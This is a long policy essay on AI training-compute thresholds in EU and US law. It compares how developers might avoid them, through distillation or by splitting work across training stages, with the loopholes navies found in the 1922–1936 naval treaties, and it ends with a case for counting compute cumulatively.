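# Drafting AI thresholds that developers and technology cannot slip past

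## Thresholds, caps and the categories they leave out

An AI threshold determines which AI models or developers a law or regulation covers. The European Union and three American states base theirs on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold take on duties such as publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents. These duties generally do not apply to developers of models below it, however capable those models are.

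An AI threshold can fail without anyone breaking the law. Developers can rearrange their work to fall outside it, as navies did when they shifted their effort to cruisers and submarines after a 1922 treaty capped battleships. The technology can also change until the threshold covers the wrong models, even if no developer is trying to avoid it.

### How developers make a model

A language model is essentially a very long formula containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text cut into tokens (short words or fragments of words). The model predicts each next token, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. After several trillion tokens, the model can continue almost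 any text plausibly, but it follows instructions badly.

The next stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a human rater or a program scores the attempts (for example, by checking whether code passes its tests), and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Pre-training once took nearly all the computing, but since about 2024 developers have put a growing share into reinforcement learning.

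After that, people use the model, and its parameters normally stay fixed. Running the model also takes computing power, called inference compute. The newer "reasoning" models need a lot of it because they generate long stretches of working before they answer. A developer can avoid much of the early computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

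The laws measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. They use the total number of operations, like the litres of fuel a journey takes, rather than the speed. A developer could get roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second out of the standard training chip of 2023. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and ten thousand chips reach the same total in 290 days.

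Nobody has to meter the chips to get a decent estimate. For pre-training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from what happens to each token. As the model makes its prediction, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the formula to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4.

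Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP. The model would be close in size to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Its training compute is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The run would cross the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through, but would need about 42 trillion to cross California's.

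The estimate has known gaps. In "mixture-of-experts" models, only part of the network processes each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, not the total. The formula also leaves out the operations that reinforcement learning adds when the model generates attempts to be scored, and drafters have to decide whether the statute counts them. These details can determine whether a model at nine tenths of the threshold crosses it, though they don't matter for a model at one tenth.

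### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute appealed to lawmakers for two reasons. The first is its link to performance. Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. In OpenAI's version of these "scaling laws", the error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. These laws describe text prediction, and how far they carry over to dangerous abilities is disputed, but they gave lawmakers a reason to think that the biggest training runs would produce the most capable models. The second reason is timing. Developers budget for a run before starting it, so both the company and a regulator can know which side of the threshold a model will fall on before it exists, which is not possible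 with a test of ability.

California's legislators wrote the preference for knowing early whether a model is covered into SB 53, their statute on frontier AI (the most advanced models). The law, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. It also directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, though outsiders need some information about the chips or the model to check a developer's figure.

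The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, identifies Grok 3 as the first model to pass 10^26 and finds no strong technical basis for the definitions that followed the order. The figure survives in state statutes and in drafts before Congress, down to the phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

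### The lines in December 2026

The three state laws now share one definition, but New York's RAISE Act began with a different one. *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the original version, which covered models above 10^26 operations that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost floor and the clause on distilled models and follows California nearly word for word.

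Illinois copied the same definition into SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The signed Act keeps the 10^26 threshold (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

In Congress, the figure appears in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and in the bill that grew out of it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July. It is also in the earlier Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition under the 2025 bill, but only Congress could adopt it. The one federal instrument in operation, the June 2026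 executive order on voluntary access to frontier models, has no figure. It leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| Rule | Status | Training compute | What crossing the line brings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | Above 10^25 | A presumption, which the developer may rebut, that the model poses systemic risk | Center for Data Innovation |
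| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement on file for developers above $500 million | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Much as in California, plus yearly outside audits for developers above $500 million | Illinois General Assembly |
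| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Above 10^26 | Federal duties for frontier developers | Center for Data Innovation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Introduced in the House; since revised | Above 10^26 | Duties that grow with the developer's revenue and AI spending | U.S. House of Representatives |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Above 10^26 | Federal oversight under the Department of Energy | Biometric Update |
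| Executive order of June 2026 | In operation, voluntary | No figure | Early government access to models | Crowell & Moring |

The EU Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American ones, but it creates only a rebuttable presumption. A developer above it can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, whereas a Californian developer above 10^26 FLOP is covered however weak its model is. This lets European legislators set the threshold low and leave some of the sorting to later argument.

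In the three state laws, compute determines only whether a developer is covered, and revenue determines how heavy its obligations are. A small company with a very large model must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need the full safety framework. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes greater use of financial thresholds. It has one tier for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years, and another for those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending.

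### Caps and thresholds

Nothing in the table limits the size of model a developer may train, as a cap would. The 1922 naval treaty capped battleships at 35,000 tons, and a signatory could not get a larger one by filing paperwork. This difference changes what a developer gains by staying under the line.

A threshold lets a developer build a large model if it accepts the duties that follow. Staying below the threshold makes financial sense only if it costs less than complying, and so far the duties have been light. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue mark, and 1 per cent of the $100 million that New York's legislators first took as the cost of a frontier training run. Compliance also requires staff time and auditors, and it creates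 legal exposure because the developer must follow the safety plan it publishes. Even so, it would make little sense for a developer to cripple its best model to avoid these costs.

The exception is a developer just over the threshold, who can trim a planned run of 1.02×10^26 FLOP by a few per cent and lose almost nothing. A threshold with light duties should therefore produce some bunching just below the line and little else. A cap puts pressure on everyone who would have exceeded it, especially those who wanted to go furthest, because they can no longer go over it by accepting duties. They can give up the capability or look for it in a form the rule does not count.

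Some rules fall between these poles. New York's amended law says that no large frontier developer may develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is worded as a prohibition, but a developer can lift it by filing the statement and paying a fee. The newest federal proposals go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Because compute is one of those inputs, the center could impose a true cap on training compute without going back to Congress.

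If developers have mostly not tried to get around the 10^26 definition, that may be because being covered by it has few consequences so far. Legislators who copied the same wording into a licensing law would be relying on a definition that few developers have had a strong reason to avoid.

### Migration and drift

An uncapped category is a kind of model or activity that a rule does not count, even though it serves the same purpose as one the rule limits. Distilled models became an uncapped category in New York in March 2026, when the amendment removed the clause that had named them. A small model that has much of a frontier model's ability because it was distilled from one now falls under the Act only if its developer uses more than 10^26 operations on it, and distillation is meant to use far fewer.

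Work can end up in such a category through migration or drift. In migration, a developer moves there because of the rule. In drift, ordinary technical progress makes the threshold lose its meaning, and the developer may never have thought about the rule. A company that distils its best model to make it cheaper to run is contributing to drift, but if it does so to avoid a regulator's attention, that is migration. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened because the engineering and the resulting model are the same in both cases. The difference depends on what the developer would have done without the rule, which only the developer knows for sure.

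The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Drafters can counter migration by closing the specific loophole, and the American texts already contain several clauses that do this. Counting "integer or floating-point" operations prevents developers from escaping by switching number formats, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Adding an affiliate's revenue to the developer's own prevents escape by splitting the company. Crowell & Moring reads the three state laws as reaching any developer whose models people in those states can use, so moving abroad would not help either.

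Closing loopholes does not fix drift, which happens when a threshold becomes outdated and someone has to change the number or replace the measure. Changing the number, however, is a poor answer to migration. If a developer distils a dangerous model with 10^24 FLOP, legislators who relied on the number alone would have to lower the American threshold a hundredfold to catch it. The law would then also cover every harmless model trained with that much compute.

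A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, so more models cross it. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training methods also improve, so a given ability takes less compute each year. If the requirement halved annually (a round figure for illustration), an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25×10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the American threshold. The rule would then cover many models that are no longer exceptional and miss some that have the abilities its drafters feared.

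Cheaper compute is a reason to raise the compute threshold, and better methods are a reason to lower it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act directs the responsible official at the Commerce Department to take algorithmic efficiency into account, but allows that official only to raise the threshold, not lower it. If a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP proved able to help build a biological weapon, the official could not bring it under the Act by lowering the threshold.

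## How the naval treaties closed one gap after another, 1922 to 1936

Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers signed three treaties limiting their warships. Much of the second and third was written to close gaps that navies had found in the previous treaty. The naval record is much longer than that of AI thresholds, and it includes wording that failed as well as wording that worked.

The treaties followed a naval building race that nobody could afford. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), Britain was building the Hood, the United States had six huge Lexington-class battlecruisers under way, and Japan had started a large programme of battleships and battlecruisers. The British Admiralty found that it could neither pay for the race nor drop out while the others continued.

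### Washington, 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. The UK Foreign Office's official text, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), caps each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and the British Empire got 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches in calibre (the width of the barrel). Aircraft carriers had separate totals of 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy.

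These figures are in standard displacement. A ship's displacement is its weight, because a floating ship pushes aside its own weight in water. The treaty defined standard displacement as the weight of the ship ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers.

A capital ship was any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A navy could build as many ships within both limits as it could pay for, and submarines had no total limit either. The negotiators had discussed total limits for smaller ships, but Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, reports that the dispute grew so heated that they dropped the idea. When the powers deposited their ratifications in August 1923, France's representative declared that the ratios for battleships and carriers did not extend to any other kind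 of ship.

Navies then built "treaty cruisers", ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The negotiators had based these limits on the British Hawkins-class cruisers, and the upper limit soon became the normal size. In June 1926, William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Japan was building four cruisers of 7,100 tons and four of 10,000, and had started the smaller ones first (Hansard, *Naval Construction*).

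Each side blamed another for the race. In April 1925 the naval writer Hector Bywater accused Japan of starting it, and the Japanese Navy Department replied with figures for ships under construction, all of them in uncapped categories. According to these figures, reported in the Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925), Japan was building 21 cruisers and destroyers, totalling 82,000 tons, and 14 submarines, totalling 24,000 tons. Britain was building six cruisers, and the United States was building only submarines.

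Navies would have built some of these cruisers anyway. They were already producing fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns before the conference, and Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade whatever the rules on battleships. The treaty most clearly affected the type of cruiser they built. The U.S. Naval Institute article credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

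### A carrier too small to count

The Washington treaty defined a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons, designed "for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". The negotiators foresaw that someone might put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier, so they also limited a carrier's guns. But the definition left out smaller ships. A ship built to carry aircraft was legally not a carrier if it was 10,000 tons or less, and it did not count against a navy's carrier allowance.

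Japan designed the Ryujo to fit this gap, at a declared 8,000 tons. Construction began in November 1929 on a ship with a single hangar. The navy then doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48, and the builders added a second hangar on top of the first. The result was a narrow, top-heavy ship that went back to the dockyard within about a year of entering service in 1933. Navypedia, a warship reference site, puts its real displacement near 10,000 tons and notes that its fighting value remained limited.

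The next treaty closed the gap in April 1930, five months after work on the Ryujo began. Japan completed no other small carrier of this kind.

### The failure at Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined to take part. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) describes what the United States, Britain and Japan wanted. The Americans proposed about 250,000 tons of cruisers for themselves, enough for 25 ships of the largest size. The British wanted 70 cruisers and could afford that many only if most were small, so they proposed a separate class of light cruisers with 6-inch guns and a limit of 7,500 tons. Seventy ships of that size would total 525,000 tons, more than twice the American figure. Japan cared less about ship types than about raising its share from 60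 to 70 per cent of the American and British level.

The conference broke up after six weeks without an agreement. A single limit on total tonnage would have favoured some navies over others, depending on whether they preferred big ships or small ones, and nobody could say how many cruisers with 6-inch guns equalled one with 8-inch guns. Herbert Hoover's administration, which took office in 1929, promised to find a "yardstick" for comparing them, but American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* records that the administration never produced one.

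### London, 1930

Three years later the same three navies reached an agreement in London. According to Naval Gazing, they did so because nobody wanted to repeat Geneva and the world economy had collapsed. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Because the definition now depended on a ship's purpose, designers could no longer avoid it by building a smaller ship.

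The drafters also dealt with ships that were only partly carriers. A cruiser with a flight deck still counted as a cruiser, but no navy could fit such decks to more than a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. The drafters banned landing decks on existing battleships.

The negotiators adopted the British idea of splitting cruisers into two classes by gun size. They set separate totals for each class, and for destroyers and submarines.

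| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons (at most 18 ships) | 146,800 tons (at most 15) | 108,400 tons (at most 12) |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

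The treaty changed building plans at once. A. V. Alexander, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, told the House of Commons that month that Britain would cancel three 8-inch cruisers and Japan would stay at its existing 12. According to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he added that the United States, which had arrived at the talks with plans for 23, would now complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more.

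Article 18 let the United States exchange any of its last three 8-inch cruisers for the right to build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers. If it exchanged all three, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, against 339,000 for the British. The negotiators seem to have chosen the rate to make the totals equal, without deciding what either gun was worth in battle.

A navy could also move tonnage between 6-inch cruisers and destroyers, but only up to 10 per cent of the total for the category receiving it. Britain could therefore add at most 19,220 tons of 6-inch cruisers by giving up destroyer tonnage. It could not use destroyer tonnage for 8-inch cruisers or submarines.

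The treaty still needed a correction within weeks. Article 19 tied replacement ships to limits on each "category", and cruisers formed one category with two subdivisions, so on a loose reading a navy could scrap old 6-inch cruisers and replace them with 8-inch ones. The American ambassador wrote to Tokyo on 21 May to establish that "category" also meant "sub-category", and Japan agreed three days later. Britain confirmed the same reading in June.

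### Exemptions and the escalator clause

Gunboats and patrol craft were too minor to be worth counting, but an exemption for them could have let in a cheap destroyer. Article 8 exempted every surface warship of 600 tons or less. Between 600 and 2,000 tons, a ship was exempt only if it met four conditions together:

- no gun above 6.1 inches
- no more than four guns above 3 inches
- no equipment for launching torpedoes
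- a designed speed of no more than 20 knots

A designer trying to pass off a destroyer as a patrol ship would have had to remove its torpedoes and most of its speed, the features that made it useful. Supply ships and transports faced a longer list of restrictions, which also ruled out armour and equipment for landing aircraft.

Some existing ships, such as old minelayers and seaplane carriers, fitted no category well, so the drafters exempted them by name in an annex. These exemptions could not serve as a pattern for new ships. With a few listed exceptions, a new ship built for the same work counted in whichever combat category its features matched, unless it met the Article 8 conditions.

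The totals in the table bound only the three largest navies, because France and Italy refused to accept that part of the treaty. This left Britain exposed if France built heavily. Article 21, the "escalator clause", therefore allowed any of the three to exceed its totals if it judged that new warship construction by a country outside the limits materially affected its security. That navy's government had to tell the other two which categories it would increase, by how much and why, and they could then make proportionate increases.

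The clause let a worried government change one number without leaving the treaty, but only in response to shipbuilding by outsiders. Shipbuilding by the other two governments did not trigger it, and neither did a new weapon or a better way of building ships.

### The next set of gaps

Japan's cabinet approved a building programme in November 1930, seven months after the treaty was signed. The programme provided for 39 warships, to use up the allowance in each limited category. It also funded weapons that the treaty did not cover, expanding the navy's air service to 14 air groups. Japan made this shift deliberately, using the treaty's limits as the starting point for its plan.

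The uncounted ships included four torpedo boats of about 530 tons. Papers Past's *The Naval Race*, a newspaper report from 1933, called them "mystery" boats and gave their speed as about 40 knots. At 601 tons, the same design would have failed the exemption on both torpedoes and speed. Below 600 tons, size was the only test, and the designers took full advantage of this. They overloaded the hull, and one of the boats, the Tomozuru, capsized in heavy weather in March 1934.

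The rule on cruisers left a larger gap. The 1930 treaty limited the guns of a light cruiser but still allowed it to weigh 10,000 tons, as much as a heavy one. According to Navypedia, Japan had 50,955 tons of light cruisers left to build before the end of 1936. Its naval staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, leaving 55 tons unused. The first four became the Mogami class. Their designers started from plans for an improved 8-inch cruiser that the treaty had stopped, and gave each ship fifteen 6.1-inch guns.

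The United States followed Japan in building large 6-inch cruisers, and Britain answered both with a 9,000-ton class. According to the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships*, quoted in Papers Past's *Empire's Navy*, each British ship had three fewer guns than its American and Japanese rivals.

Japan later gave the Mogamis bigger guns. *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, lists ten 8-inch guns in place of the original fifteen smaller ones. The 1930 treaty had classified cruisers by the size of their guns, which a dockyard could replace, so once the treaty expired Japan could turn light cruisers into heavy ones without building new hulls.

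The new definition of a carrier had a similar weakness. It depended on what a ship was designed for, and a navy could design a ship for one job while planning to convert it for another. Japan laid down the Taigei in 1933 as a submarine tender, a supply ship for submarines, but planned for its later conversion into a carrier. The conversion began in December 1941, and the ship returned to service a year later as the carrier Ryuho, with room for more than 30 aircraft. The Washington treaty had banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, but neither treaty banned similar preparations on a navy's own support ships.

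### London, 1936

By 1935 Japan no longer wanted a smaller share than Britain and the United States. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation to the next London conference, told a Senate committee in May 1936 that Japan had asked for a "common upper limit", which would have replaced the 5-5-3 ratio with equality (Davis 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). The other powers refused, and Japan walked out after a few weeks. Only Britain and the United States were willing to renew the totals.

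The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed on 25 March 1936 dropped the earlier limits on total tonnage. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, restricts the kinds of ship that a signatory could build. The drafters wanted to hold new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, but any ship above 10,000 tons still counted as a capital ship. A navy could have built a 12,000-ton cruiser and legally called it a small battleship. The drafters had to solve this problem, which the earlier limits on total tonnage had kept small.

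The 1936 London treaty created a zone of no construction between cruisers and capital ships. Until 1943, no signatory could start a cruiser above 8,000 tons, any cruiser with 8-inch guns, or a standard capital ship below 17,500 tons. A separate rule required capital ships to have main guns of at least 10 inches. Signatories could therefore build nothing between 8,000 and 17,500 tons except carriers and support ships. The width of the zone also gave some protection against false figures. A cruiser 20 per cent over the limit would weigh 9,600 tons, which is still far too light to pass as a capital ship.

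The definition of a carrier changed again, to cover ships "designed or adapted primarily" for operating aircraft at sea. The earlier texts had required this to be a ship's exclusive purpose. "Adapted" brought in converted ships, and "primarily" brought in ships that also had another use.

The treaty also required disclosure before construction. In 1930 the parties had agreed to report most new ships within a month after laying the keel. Now each party had to send the others its building programme every year, followed by fifteen particulars of each ship, including its weight, dimensions, engine power and guns. The party then had to wait four months before starting work on the ship. An important change to the design restarted the four months, and a conversion that moved a ship into another category needed the same notice. The conversion rule would have applied to the Taigei if Japan had signed.

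Advance notice reduced the fastest builder's advantage by giving its rivals time to respond. A 1939 account held by the National Library of New Zealand objected that the rules hampered the country with the most developed shipbuilding industry.

Several limits could change without a new conference. The maximum gun calibre for battleships fell to 14 inches, but it would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit returned to 16 inches. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, a signatory could depart from them after notifying the others and consulting for three months. In February 1938 Britain threatened to use this right unless Japan disclosed its plans, and France and the United States sent similar notes. A Japanese Admiralty official quoted in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers* saw no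 reason to change policy.

Davis admitted to the senators that losing the totals was regrettable, but he thought the looser treaty might last longer. He argued that its predecessors had failed because they were too rigid. His argument has some merit, but Japan had not joined the treaty, so it could no longer limit the navy that worried the other powers most.

### Ships that weighed more than their papers

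The powers could see how many ships a rival had and roughly how big their guns were, but not what the ships weighed, and several governments lied about the weight.

The best evidence comes from Germany, which agreed with Britain in 1935 to keep its navy to 35 per cent of British tonnage and to follow the treaty rules on individual ships. A German memorandum of February 1938, preserved in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), lists the true displacement of each new battleship beside the figure given to the British. For the largest design, of 56,200 tons, the officers were still choosing between false figures of 43,000, 45,000 and 46,850. One office advised against reporting more than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

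The Italian cruiser Gorizia came out at 11,683 tons, according to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, although the treaty allowed 10,000.

| Ship | Declared or permitted tons | Actual tons | Excess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | Nuremberg Trials Project |
| "F", later the Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | Nuremberg Trials Project |
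| Gorizia (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% | Military Wiki |
| Ryujo (Japan) | 8,000 | about 10,000 | about 25% | Navypedia |
| Mogami (Japan) | 8,500 | 14,000 (American estimate, 1942) | 65% | Division of Naval Intelligence |

The Mogami figure is not comparable with the others because it is a wartime estimate, made after the ship had received heavier guns. It therefore combines the original false declaration with later additions and possibly error. Without it, the excess ranges from 17 to about 25 per cent.

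The German memorandum also suggests how the concealment worked. It gives one length and one beam (width) for each ship, presumably because foreign observers could check these from outside. It gives two figures for draught, the depth of hull under the water. The Scharnhorst was 226 metres long and 30 wide, and the navy understated its draught by 1.05 metres. If the hull at the waterline filled about 70 per cent of a rectangle of that size, the missing slice comes to roughly 5,100 tons of seawater, close to the 5,300 tons that the navy hid. (The match is looser for the "F", at about 4,900 tons against 6,700.)

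Because standard displacement excluded fuel, a false tonnage figure was hard to expose. A ship that sat too deep in the water might have had full tanks. An inspector would have needed to go aboard to check, and none of the three treaties provided for inspections.

The treaties restrained even the navies that cheated. Naval Gazing argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton one with 10-inch guns. An overweight ship had to look plausible for its declared length and armament, which limited how much a government could cheat.

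### Wordings that held

The most reliable clauses made it easy for a ship to fall under a rule and hard for it to gain an exemption. A ship counted as a capital ship if either its weight or its gun calibre exceeded the limit, so designers had to stay within both. Ships between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they passed every test. Where the drafters used a single test, as they did in exempting boats under 600 tons, Japan built boats right up to the limit.

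Defining carriers by purpose also helped prevent the evasion it was written to stop. Governments could still evade the definition by converting other ships into carriers, but this was slower and more awkward. Japan had to build the Taigei as another type of ship and later convert it. The 1936 wording addressed this by requiring notice of conversions, but it worked only among governments that had agreed to report honestly.

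Limits were easier to enforce on features that outsiders could observe. In the cases above, governments misreported weight and draught, but the guns and the number of ships were roughly as declared. A government could still change a visible feature later, as Japan did when it replaced the Mogami's guns. Whether software has any feature that outsiders can observe as easily as a gun or a hull is a separate question.

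### Did the repairs work?

On the favourable reading, the naval treaties worked for as long as the parties wanted limits. The conferences at Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930 faced the same gap in the cruiser rules, and neither had a standard for comparing ships. The governments were more willing to compromise in 1930 because they were short of money and anxious to avoid another failure. Hall's Oxford thesis (1982) puts the low point of Anglo-American relations in 1927, just after Geneva. The treaties' later collapse also fits this reading, since Japan wanted equality with the two largest navies, which a better definition of a cruiser would not have provided.

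On a sceptical reading, the competition never stopped, and each repair to the treaties only moved it to other types of ship. Limits on battleships led navies to build cruisers with 8-inch guns, and limits on those led to large cruisers with 6-inch guns. Japan's programme of November 1930 funded both the ships the treaty permitted and whatever it left out. France and Italy, which were not bound by the 1930 totals, kept developing new types between a destroyer and a cruiser.

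The sceptics are right that the treaties shifted effort into ships the rules didn't cover, but those ships were worse than the ones navies would have built if free to choose. The Ryujo was unstable and a torpedo boat capsized because designers tried to fit too much into ships small enough to escape the rules. The Mogami is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, because it began as a near-substitute for a heavy cruiser and later became one. How much closing a gap achieved depended on how good the next-best ship was. Similarly, if a developer can avoid a compute threshold by distilling a smaller model, the threshold's effect depends on how good that model is.

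## The case for counting all the compute that went into a model

Supporters of compute thresholds attribute gaps such as distillation to how the statutes count compute, rather than to the use of compute as a measure. They favour cumulative counting, which adds up the operations from every stage that contributed to a model.

Supporters of a full count start from the many ways a developer can use compute to make a model more capable. It can lengthen pre-training, add reinforcement learning, generate better training data or build on an existing model. A statute that counts only pre-training will treat two equally capable models differently if their developers divided the compute differently between stages. Under a full count, moving compute from one stage to another leaves the total unchanged, and the developer can still estimate that total before training begins. The 1930 naval treaty extended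 total limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for similar reasons.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, set out a detailed version of the proposal that would count the later stages of training and adjust for techniques that get more ability out of each operation. The case for counting those stages is much better supported than the case for the adjustments.

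### What existing texts count

Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether the later stages of training counted towards its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that if a developer fine-tuned an existing model until the combined training compute passed 10^26 operations, the order might not have covered the result, although it would have covered a new model trained with the same total.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, included a second threshold for fine-tuned models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Because this second threshold applied only when the starting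 model was already covered, a base model of 9×10^25 operations, fine-tuned with another 9×10^25, would apparently not have been covered, even though the total was 1.8×10^26.

The bill also left the original developer with some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", a category meant for smaller modifications. This included copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill did not count a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards as either a covered model or a derivative, unless they had also combined it with other software. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and seem to have carried a cost condition over from the clause on large modifications into the one meant to cover everything smaller.

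The statute that California did enact, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a single sum that "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This closes the gap in SB 1047, because the starting model no longer has to be above the threshold. The list omits synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. A court might read "include" as allowing items that aren't listed, but a developer could argue that generating data isn't training. Drafters who want synthetic data in the sum should name it in the statute.

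A recital in the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, lists synthetic data generation with pre-training and fine-tuning among the activities whose compute counts towards a model's total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

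Under the guidelines, a developer that builds on existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, adds the compute that went into them. A developer that generates private synthetic data counts every sample, including the ones it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning would bring in the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The Commission leaves out:

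- compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- tests and other diagnostic work that do not improve the model
- research that helps only through what people learn from it
- training of the parent model in distillation
- training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning

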